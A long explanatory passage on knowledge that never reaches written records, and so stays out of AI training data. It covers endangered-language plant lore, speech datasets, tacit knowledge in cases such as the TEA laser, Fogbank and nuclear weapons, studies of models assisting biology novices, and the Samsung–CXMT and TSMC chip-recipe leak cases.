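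The languages that carry knowledge of medicinal plants are in more danger than the plants themselves. Swiss Plant Science Web's *Language extinction triggers loss of unique medicinal knowledge* reports that endangered languages held over 86 percent of the unique medicinal knowledge in North America and Amazonia, and 31 percent in New Guinea, while fewer than 5 percent of the plant species were threatened.

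The study doesn't show whether any of the remedies work, because it records only which plants people use for which complaints. If several peoples had independently chosen the same plant for the same complaint, that would be weak evidence that it helps, but uses recorded in only one language lack even this support. Some Amazonian knowledge has proved medically useful, such as how to make curare, a South American arrow poison that anaesthetists began using in 1942 to relax patients' muscles during surgery. But many peoples made curare, so the study wouldn't have counted it as unique to one language.

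*The forest of knowledge under global change* (Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte, 2026) collected 90,536 reports of Amazonian plant use from 700 publications and found that 74 percent of the uses were recorded in only one culture. Other cultures may know some of these uses too, since five cultures supplied 47 percent of the reports and half of the region's Indigenous groups don't appear in the literature at all. In Papua New Guinea, only about a fifth of language groups have any plant uses on record.

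These counts come from published sources, so the uses in them are already written down, even those known to speakers of only one language. Mongabay's *extinction of indigenous languages leads to loss of exclusive knowledge* reports that the 2021 study took its Amazonian plants from a 1990 book by the botanist Richard Schultes. That book could be in a model's training data, but the data probably lacks the dose, the preparation and everything known to groups that researchers never visited.

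Cámara-Leret and colleagues estimate that recorded Amazonian plant knowledge would shrink by 26 percent if all the region's endangered languages disappeared. The estimate assumes that knowledge always disappears with its language, and that knowledge from reports that don't name a language is safe. Without the second assumption, the loss would be 61 percent. The database doesn't separate current plant uses from abandoned ones.

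The evidence on whether language and knowledge disappear together is mixed. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea*, a survey of students, found that skill in an Indigenous language closely predicted knowledge of birds and plant uses. But *Nine Centuries, Seven Words*, a study of villages in southern Italy, found that people first stopped gathering the plants, then forgot how to use them, while the oldest generation still remembered the names. A linguist who records the last speakers of a language may therefore collect plant names after the knowledge of how to use the plants is gone.

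### Recording projects in 2025 and 2026

Most new recordings are used to train speech recognisers, which researchers evaluate by word error rate. This measure is like the character error rate for scanned text, but counts whole words.

| Project | Recorded hours | Languages | Error rate on spontaneous speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's new recordings | 3,350 | 348 | about 20% of characters |
| WAXAL | over 14,100, of which about 2,340 transcribed | 19 | 42 to 51% of words |
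| African Next Voices | over 9,000 | at least 13 | 24 to 32% of words, in a test that included other recordings |

Meta aimed to record ten hours of speech in each language, from ten paid speakers. Its best-known result is a character error rate of 10 percent or less in 78 percent of 1,570 languages. This overstates the model's accuracy on spontaneous speech, because many of the test recordings are clear readings of religious text by a few speakers. In one comparison, a version of the model had an error rate of 2.9 percent on such readings and 20.3 percent on Meta's own recordings of spontaneous speech. Among languages with less than ten hours of training data, only 36 percent had an error rate of 10 percent or less.

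Google's project with African universities and companies concentrated on fewer languages. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2021 and 2024 the project's partners asked 5,021 people to describe pictures in their own words. The team then trained three existing models further on each language. The models' average word error rates ranged from 51 to 123 percent before this training and from 42 to 51 percent after it. Their character error rates after training were lower, at 12 to 21 percent, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong and words in many of these languages are long.

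The Gates Foundation funds African Next Voices, a project made up of separate collections by local teams. The Malian team recorded 612 hours of Bambara from 512 speakers, and about 423 hours remained after processing, according to *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025). Another team worked in South Africa, and *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) presents its dataset.

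In *AfriVox-v2*, Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026) used parts of these collections to compare speech recognition models on everyday speech in 14 languages. The average word error rate was 24 percent for a model from their own company, Intron Health, and 32 percent for both Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a Meta model. The team used its own model's errors to find recordings to check and possibly remove, which may have helped that model slightly. Gemini did worst on farming, at 37 percent, though the test had only 1.4 hours of farming speech. On sentences containing numbers, where an error could change a dose or a planting distance, even the best model got 20 percent of words wrong.

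The three projects have recorded about 26,500 hours. At an ordinary speaking pace, complete transcripts would come to roughly 300 million tokens, or 0.003 percent of the cleaned pool for Olmo 3. People speak more than 100 trillion tokens a day. Most of the recordings also weren't meant to capture specialist knowledge. Meta asked speakers, for example, whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. One speaker who was asked to imagine life as a bird described in detail how local species nest, but such moments depended on luck, and collecting a healer's methods would require interviewing healers.

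### Inclusion and control

Some communities want more recording. Keren and colleagues report that over 170 new language communities joined Common Voice, Mozilla's volunteer speech collection, with support from a fund that Meta helped finance. They argue that leaving a language out also does harm, because its recorded stories remain unsearchable and younger speakers may switch to a language that works with their phones.

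Others object that outsiders take a community's language and return little. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of researchers and activists, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). The network wrote them in response to FAIR, an older set of principles for making scientific data easy to find and reuse. Under CARE, the people the data is about decide who may use it.

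In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of Māori speech from volunteers in ten days and used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser. It kept control of the recordings rather than releasing them openly, because it feared that large companies would use them to sell the language back to its speakers.

It is hard to release data openly and still control how it is used. The African partners in WAXAL own what they collected, but anyone can download it, so ownership gives them little power over later uses. Paying speakers doesn't settle the matter either, because a speaker may willingly sell stories that other members of the community consider theirs too. Some Aboriginal Australian knowledge is restricted to initiated men or to women, and its holders would consider a complete public archive a breach of their law. Even perfect speech recognition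 for every language would not make this knowledge public.

### Where the gap bears on production

Most of the knowledge that models lack from oral traditions and unwritten languages concerns a particular place or people, such as where fish spawn, how a community treats a fever, who may use a pasture, and what a ceremony means. This knowledge is essential to the people who live there but of little use to industries such as steel and microchip manufacturing, which mostly operate in languages with extensive written records.

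*Biocultural diversity and crop improvement* argues that Indigenous knowledge of where species grow, what they need and how people use them complements laboratory science, and that people often pass it on only by word of mouth. A farmer who knows which local sorghum survives a dry year, for example, could save a plant breeder several seasons of trials, though the breeder would still have to grow it to be sure. Such knowledge can also benefit forestry, fishing and the search for new drugs.

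## How much practical skill has never been written down?

Some unrecorded knowledge is already in words, such as a chant that lists the stars to steer by, but much practical skill isn't. Nobody knows how much of this skill there is, and it can't be counted in tokens because it isn't text. Researchers can, however, study what happens when people try to do something from documents alone, and how well models answer questions whose answers experts believe are unpublished.

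### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick out a friend's face among thousands but can't explain how. Engineers have since trained computers to do the same with millions of labelled photographs, without anyone writing down the rules. Written descriptions of faces would not have been enough, but a machine can sometimes learn what people can't state if it has enough examples of the skill in use.

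The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* that Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge covers three different things. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe but haven't. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by spending time among its members.

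Most skilled work involves all three. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that depends on shared standards.

A language model can learn relational knowledge once somebody writes it down. Collins thinks writing it down is easy, at least a bit at a time. People leave things out to keep them secret, or because they don't realize the other person needs to know. But new techniques keep producing new unwritten details, so the written record is always behind.

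Collins thinks that science could in principle explain somatic knowledge too. But understanding the explanation doesn't give someone the skill. A model that has read the physics of cycling could advise a learner, who would still need to practice. A robot would also need practice, or recordings of people moving.

Collective knowledge is the kind that Collins thinks nobody can make explicit in the foreseeable future. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) illustrates it with an experiment in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a well-written paper by a physics professor. They recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author and the style seemed wrong. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements by talking in small, closed groups, to which models have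 no access. They concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources. This seems quite likely for some criteria, since citations reflect a journal's reputation.

Some evidence also suggests that models can learn standards nobody has spelled out. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people judged them, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or readers voted for a joke. They trained some models to predict the judgements from explicit criteria and others to predict them from the texts themselves. The models trained on the texts predicted better in all seven fields, and the gap was widest for peer review and creative writing. The gap also tended to grow with the number of judges, as one would expect if the unstated standards were held collectively.

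The team says it ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but it doesn't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. The judgements are all about texts, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn to judge a weld by reading about welds.

Philosophers sometimes use the term "tacit knowledge" differently. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, meaning roughly an internal structure that explains behaviour. A child who follows grammar rules but cannot state them has this kind of knowledge. A model could have it and still lack everything that laboratory workers pass on only in person, so Budding's claim is compatible with Collins's.

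### Who managed to copy the TEA laser

Collins's best-known evidence concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, and other laboratories wanted their own. Anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He conducted interviews at all seven and later visited the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. He also looked for groups working alone by sending a questionnaire to every British physics department and searching grant applications and citations, but found none.

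Several people he spoke to had tried to copy the laser using written sources alone, and none had succeeded. Every laboratory that did copy it had learned from a laboratory with a working one, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Two attempts failed when the informant "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

Contact wasn't always enough. Visitors often went home, built a laser that didn't work, and had to call or visit again. One British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

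The missing details could be very simple, like one Collins described in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, on the bench, but the wire to the top electrode was then too long for the laser to work. People who had visited another laboratory built a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. They could do this without knowing why it helped. Builders generally explained it only later in terms of inductance, an electrical property that increases with the length of the wire.

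Written information could also mislead. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and implied that the electrodes had to be very precise. A British team found them impossible to make. Another British team filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Rivalry was part of the reason laboratories didn't cooperate more, and one scientist said he told visitors the truth, but "not the whole truth". Collins estimates that better cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

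Collins chose a new, experimental field and acknowledges that it suited his argument unusually well. He also accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without help. Two European laboratories were no more than six months behind the Canadians on one of the later designs. The study therefore shows that laboratories didn't learn from documents, but leaves open whether they could have.

A later article was more detailed, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory trying to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

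Much of this knowledge was relational, as Collins later recognised. A model trained now could have read the detailed article and Collins's explanation of the capacitor, neither of which existed in 1970. But with a device invented last year, the model would be in the same position as the early builders.

In another, much longer dispute, physicists in Moscow reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that laboratories in Britain and the United States couldn't reproduce for some twenty years. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) describes the mistrust this caused, but calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". Collins, who studied the case, found that the Western physicists succeeded after the two sides worked together in person. The Russians had tricks they hadn't thought worth publishing, such as greasing a thread by drawing it across the bridge of the nose.

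### Fogbank and the F-1 engine

Organisations can also lose skills they once had. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish one type of warhead and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left.

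Workers built a new facility and followed the surviving records, but the product didn't meet the requirements. According to a 2009 account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and a modern cleaning step removed it. The original workers had not known the impurity mattered. The problem delayed the programme by about a year and cost some $69 million.

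The process worked because of something that nobody knew, which goes beyond tacit knowledge as Collins describes it. Better records or interviews with every retired worker would therefore not have solved the problem, and the knowledge had to come from new experiments.

Five F-1 engines lifted the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The engine's drawings survive, despite a popular story that NASA lost them, but they don't fully describe it. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center discovered this in 2012 and 2013, when they took an old engine apart and test-fired one of its components, looking for ideas for a new rocket. Welders and fitters had built each engine largely by hand and adjusted parts as they went, and many of these changes were only in people's heads or private notes.

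The engineers made up for some of this by scanning the old parts in 3D, but a scan shows where a weld is, not how the welder made it. A lost skill is a serious problem only if there's no other way to get the same result. The engineers had little reason to recover all the old skills, since a modern version would use fewer parts and replace much of the hand welding.

### Can people forget how to build nuclear weapons?

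In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people hold but have not recorded in equations or diagrams. If governments stopped designing nuclear weapons and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in an important sense have been "uninvented". Anyone who wanted to build them again could not simply copy the old designs and would have to repeat some of the original work.

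They base this on the history of weapons programmes and on designers' recollections. In The Independent, they write that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos in the Second World War because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

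Later programmes give some support to the argument. Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947 and tested one in 1952, taking longer than the American project had, although several of the British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But much of that time was spent producing nuclear material, so the dates are weak evidence about design skill.

An American experiment in the 1960s points the other way. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and its experts judged the result credible. But the physicists didn't have to build anything, and experienced staff told them how their imagined tests would have turned out. The experiment suggests that design is easier to relearn than manufacture.

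Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* raises a related difficulty for the argument, which is that if newer nuclear programmes weren't recruiting experienced Soviet designers, they must have found or trained workers some other way. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, asks how essential tacit knowledge is to a country that also needs nuclear material, money and institutions able to run a large construction project. A country short of any of these would probably be unable to build a bomb, whatever its engineers knew.

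The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but its laboratories have tried to preserve design skills through simulation and smaller experiments. Because design work can continue without tests, the argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented through the loss of tacit knowledge requires the whole community of designers to disappear. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats this loss as only one part of irreversible disarmament, along with dismantling institutions and materials and changing what the weapons mean to people.

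Fogbank supports a modest version of the claim. Within about a decade, the government lost the ability to make a material, and it had to do new research to recover that ability. The loss MacKenzie and Spinardi describe is better understood as a delay, whose length depends on how many skilled people are left and how much money the government will spend.

### A hard test that models did well on

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, suggests that experts can misjudge what is undocumented, since models should do badly on questions about knowledge that was never written down. Virologists wrote questions about practical problems in laboratory work, aiming for knowledge that is hard to find in print. OpenAI's o3, a model released that year, scored 43.8 percent, while experts who could use the internet averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities.

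The score depends on the version of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and gives an expert score of 21.1 percent on the other 107. Results on those text-only questions don't show how well a model would interpret a photograph of a failed experiment.

The high score has two likely explanations. The answers may have been written down in a thesis or forum thread that the virologists hadn't seen, or the model may have worked them out from related facts. In either case, experts' beliefs about what is undocumented are a poor guide to what a model can answer.

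Virologists who answer fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly can still run a laboratory, so the test can't be measuring everything that makes them competent.

### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The five tasks modelled the main stages of making a virus, using a harmless one.

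The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with models completed all three, as did five without. The table compares these results with the team's assumptions when planning the trial and with a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters.

| Success rate (percent) | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, planning assumption | 18.8 | 40.4 |
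| Three core tasks, forecast | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| Three core tasks, result | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Cell culture alone, result | 55.3 | 68.8 |

The trial found no significant benefit on the main outcome, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed one. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it is consistent with anything from considerable harm to a large benefit. Given the internet group's success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

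Other measures favoured the models slightly. On cell culture, the difference just missed statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the team devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It put the success rate with models at about 1.4 times the rate without them, but with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

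The two studies are compatible, partly because the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit and partly because they measure different things. The virology test states each problem clearly in an expert's vocabulary. A novice first has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask, and then judge the answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why models helped their participants less than test scores would predict. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences or materials, and people with models asked for the right materials about as often as people without them. Heavier users did no better at cell culture. During the trial, people with models lost confidence in them, while people without models became more convinced that they would have helped.

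Some of the skill was also manual and visual. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if keeping a sample sterile is easier to learn by imitation than from text. Long procedures are also hard to complete without a mistake. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each of 22 steps right has only about a 10% chance of completing them all on the first attempt. Participants could try again, but they had only eight weeks.

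The trial used models from mid-2025, so newer ones may help novices more. Practice in asking good questions could also help, since most participants had only four hours of training beyond their own experience.

### How much skill leaves a trace in text?

The trial also contains evidence for the opposite view, that a good deal of practical skill has been recorded. More than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which the team had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Videos, web pages and discussion forums contained enough of what a mentor would have shown them for a beginner to find and use.

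Forums are a plausible source of practical knowledge because questions prompt people to explain what they would otherwise leave out. In 1971, a physicist whose laser failed might have telephoned another laboratory, leaving no record of the advice. Today she might post a photograph on a forum, where a stranger might tell her to move the capacitor closer. A model could learn the common faults and their remedies from a few hundred such exchanges, even if the manual mentions none of them. This supports the view of Liu and colleagues that models can learn from the traces of how people solve problems.

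Videos capture more practical skill than text does, but a model trained only on the transcripts gets little of it. "Tilt the flask like this" is useless without the picture. A model trained on the images can learn what a correct movement looks like, but not how hard to press.

Software should be the best case for learning practical skill from records, because programmers keep the code, the error reports and the discussion of each change. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, is still sceptical, arguing that tacit knowledge leaves only "scant shadows" in digital records. She reports that researchers at a 2026 software architecture conference used AI to reconstruct the design of programs from their code. They largely recovered how the parts fit together, but mostly failed to recover the ideas behind the arrangement. This result does not show whether a model would do better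 if it also had the programmers' discussions.

Physical work leaves far fewer records. Shaw recalls visiting a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring to a central control room. The managers found they had less control than they had expected, because experienced operators had been noticing new smells and changes in sound as they walked around the plant. The instruments recorded none of this, so nobody could have trained a model on it, and the operators had probably never listed the signs they relied on. A firm could install microphones and chemical sensors, or record its experts at work, but it would first have to suspect that its workers were noticing things its instruments missed.

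How much practical skill gets written down also depends on who is free to share it. Home brewers and amateur machinists post their failures in detail, and other people reply. An engineer at a chip factory may solve equally instructive problems every week, but her employment contract usually forbids her to post them.

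## What do chipmakers know that they do not publish?

Chipmakers guard their documents as closely as companies in any industry. Two recent criminal cases have made some of the contents public, and one also gives an idea of how far a rival can get with a copied recipe.

### How a factory makes a chip

A factory builds chips in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film of material and another coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, to print the pattern in the resist. An etching machine removes the film that the resist leaves uncovered, usually with plasma, an electrically charged gas. Other machines clean, heat and polish the wafer between these steps. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, so making one takes hundreds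 of steps and about three months.

The process recipe sets the order of the steps and how each machine should run. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) lists settings for an etching step, such as the power of two energy sources and the rate at which the machine pulses them. Engineers judge the result by measuring the holes' depth, width at the top and bulge, and how much of the protective mask remains. *DANA* (2024) notes that etching has dozens of settings and that a poor recipe can erode the mask or distort the pattern.

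Engineers can't tune each machine separately, because each step starts from whatever the previous one left behind. If the deposition machine lays down a slightly thicker film, an etch of the usual length may not get through it. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* explains that the properties of a photoresist also limit which machine settings can work, and that the needs of mass production limit which photoresists a chemist can usefully design.

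### Why small errors matter

Yield is the share of chips that work. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the yield is pⁿ. With 600 steps that each succeed 99.9 percent of the time, about 55 percent of chips work. At 99.99 percent, about 94 percent do, and at 99 percent, only about one in 400 does.

The formula is a simplification, because failures in a real factory aren't independent and a large chip is more likely than a small one to catch a stray particle. But it shows why general knowledge of chipmaking isn't enough. If a model suggested settings that worked 99 times in 100 at every step, almost none of the finished chips would work.

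A factory doesn't have to get every step right at the start, though. Engineers measure wafers, trace faults and adjust the recipe, so yield usually rises over months. Tracing faults is slow, partly because contamination or low yield can spread through several later steps before anyone detects it (Yanguas-Gil, 2026, *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*). The record of these faults and fixes is among the things chipmakers don't publish.

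### Who holds which knowledge

| Knowledge | Who holds it | How much is in open text |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of transistors and materials | Anyone who reads the literature | Most of it |
| Design rules, such as the smallest gap allowed between two wires | The chipmaker, and customers who sign a confidentiality agreement | Rules for a few old processes, and academic imitations |
| Machine manuals and starting settings | Toolmakers and the factories they supply | Little |
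| Full recipes and yield records | The chipmaker | Almost nothing |
| Judgement about which setting to change | Experienced engineers | Scattered traces |

Chipmakers describe parts of their processes in patents, but they share design rules only under contract. Researchers without a contract have to use substitutes such as FreePDK45, an academic imitation of a 45-nanometre process. Intel began selling 45-nanometre chips in 2007. No factory can make chips designed with FreePDK45.

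Toolmakers such as Lam Research and Tokyo Electron know their own machines best, and they usually supply starting recipes. A chipmaker's engineers then retune the machines for their own products, so the toolmaker may not know which settings its best customers use.

### Copying what nobody understands

Chipmakers don't fully understand their own recipes, and Intel's "Copy Exactly" policy accounts for this. In the 1980s, yields tended to fall when Intel moved a process to a new factory, partly because engineers there made changes they thought were harmless. Under the policy, a new factory copies everything that might affect the process, including the machines, the chemicals and details of the piping, and engineers then check that their measurements match the original site's. They can make an exception only if an exact copy is impossible or a change has an overwhelming advantage.

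Intel could in principle have tested whether each pipe fitting mattered, but copying the fitting was cheaper. Its factories therefore probably contain many details that have no effect and a few that, much like the impurity in Fogbank, matter for reasons nobody has worked out. The policy doesn't show how many there are of each, and Intel had other reasons to standardise, such as being able to move production between sites.

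A model trained on all of Intel's recipes would learn the settings but often not the reasons for them, because the files don't contain the reasons. This would matter little to someone building an identical factory, but much more to a company with different machines, which has to work out what it can safely change.

### Samsung's recipe and CXMT

In 2016 Samsung became the first company to make DRAM, the main working memory in computers, with features of about 18 nanometres, a size the industry calls "10-nanometre class". Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing the process. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in 2016, began mass production of the same class of memory in 2023. South Korean prosecutors say CXMT used Samsung's recipe.

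Prosecutors announced indictments in December 2025. They allege that a Samsung researcher copied about 600 steps by hand from a document called the Process Recipe Plan because he thought the company would notice copied files or photographs (Diep Anh, 2025, *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*). The Korean press gives his surname as Park.

Reports disagree about how much he wrote. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* describes notes taken over five years, but that is probably the time Samsung spent on development. The Korean reporter 채 (2026) writes in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* that investigators found Park had filled 12 notebook sheets in September 2016. TechSpot, citing the newspaper Chosun Daily, also gives 12 pages.

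Even if Park wrote 300 words on each side of the twelve sheets, he had only about 12 words or numbers for each of the 600 steps, and a single etching step has dozens of settings. The notes could have held the order of the steps, the machine for each and the most important conditions, but not the full recipe.

CXMT's engineers had to supply the rest. According to Tom's Hardware, the company allegedly adjusted the recipe to suit its own machines and materials, and would still have had to check that it worked. Chen and Hsiao report in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT* that prosecutors accuse a later team, led by former Samsung employee Yang, of validating and testing the technology for mass production. Prosecutors also say CXMT obtained process technology from SK hynix, another Korean memory maker, through a subcontractor in 2020.

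South Korean courts have ruled on some of these allegations. The position in autumn 2026 was as follows.

| Person | Role, according to courts or prosecutors | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Park | Copied the recipe by hand | In China, under an Interpol notice |
| Kim | First head of development at CXMT; obtained Samsung's data | More than six years in prison after a retrial in April 2026; he and prosecutors could still appeal |
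| Jeon | Conspired in the leak and used the data | Seven years in April 2026; now admits it on appeal |
| Yang and most other defendants | Developed and tested the process at CXMT | On trial; they deny knowing that the recipe was stolen |

Kim was first sentenced to seven years in prison, which an appeal court cut to six. In February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on whether he had acquired, used and disclosed trade secrets. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* describes the retrial. Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) covers Jeon's conviction the day before and cites a report that CXMT had paid him about 2.9 billion won over six years.

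Jeon denied the charges throughout his first trial. In August 2026 he testified that CXMT had planned from the start to use Samsung's recipe and had no research facilities when it was founded, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*. In September he apologised to Samsung in court. By his account, CXMT's own first version of the recipe was poor, but after Park joined, the company quickly completed a version with 615 steps, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards.

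His testimony is useful but not conclusive. He was appealing his sentence, which gave him a reason to cooperate, and his job was planning equipment investment, not designing processes. He said he was "100 percent" certain that the recipe was Samsung's, but he inferred this from CXMT's spending. The company ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment all at once in 2018, and he thought no company would do that without a recipe it knew would work.

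Prosecutors say that CXMT's materials matched Samsung's by 98.2 percent, and investigators found photographs of the recipe on a server in 2022. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what prosecutors compared, because any two companies that make DRAM follow many of the same steps. The defendants argue that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and memories. The effect on Samsung might have been much the same either way, but the law treats copying a document very differently from using an employee's experience.

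The case is good evidence that a recipe saves a competitor years of trial and error. But CXMT still took seven years to go from copying the recipe to mass-producing this memory, even though it could recruit Samsung's engineers at several times their old salaries. Some of that time went into building factories and buying machines, so the seven years don't show how long the engineers needed to fill the gaps in the recipe. Still, the delay suggests that a model given the same 12 sheets would be a long way from a working process.

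### The TSMC leak

In the second case, the chipmaker's secrets went to one of its suppliers. Chen Li-ming left TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, for the Taiwan subsidiary of Tokyo Electron. *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, reports that from August 2023 Chen asked former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops so that he could photograph the screens. Another TSMC engineer, who had no access to the database, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's password and sent Chen more photographs.

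The files covered TSMC's newest process, the 2-nanometre generation, and included experimental results. Kommersant's *Суд Тайваня вынес приговоры по делу о выдаче Tokyo Electron наработок TSMC* adds that some of the material concerned etching equipment and that investigators also found data on a 14-nanometre process in the subsidiary's cloud storage.

According to the court, Chen wanted the information to help Tokyo Electron win orders for machines. In April 2026 it sentenced him to ten years in prison and three TSMC engineers to between two and six years, and fined the subsidiary 150 million Taiwan dollars (about $4.8 million). Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own investigation had found any involvement by the organisation, as Associated Press' *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026) reports. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last two appeals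 on July 30, so the prison sentences are final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

Tokyo Electron's engineers already knew how the machines worked, but Chen wanted to know how the machines performed in TSMC's process, which TSMC could learn only by running wafers through them.

### The Chinese EUV prototype

Recipes also depend on machines that few companies can build. The smallest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV lithography machines to chipmakers. The Netherlands has blocked their sale to China under pressure from the United States.

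Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the project, that a team in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The team reportedly includes former ASML engineers, who reverse-engineered parts of the company's machines, and it used components from older second-hand machines. The prototype produces EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. No court or Chinese official has confirmed any of this, and Chinese ministries didn't respond to Reuters.

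Optics seem to be a large part of the difficulty. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make and align them. An ASML engineer could describe what a mirror has to do, and a used mirror would show its shape, but neither would show how Zeiss polishes one.

The same dependence appears in older deep-ultraviolet machines, which Chinese companies already build. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun mass production by July 2026, although its machines were far from matching ASML's. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's flagship machine uses Zeiss lenses that are sold only to ASML.

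By October 2026 there was no public sign that the Shenzhen prototype had made a chip. A separate Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, had shown a 15-watt EUV light source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's sources produce several hundred watts. The startup promises a commercial product within three to five years, but experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade, as Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, said he had not yet heard of an earlier Chinese lithography machine being used in mass production.

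### Engineers against algorithms

Engineers at Lam Research have measured how much their judgement is worth in recipe development. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which players looked for settings that would etch a deep, narrow hole of a given shape. They submitted recipes to a simulator, which returned the measurements and charged them roughly what real experiments would cost. The player who reached the target at the lowest cost won.

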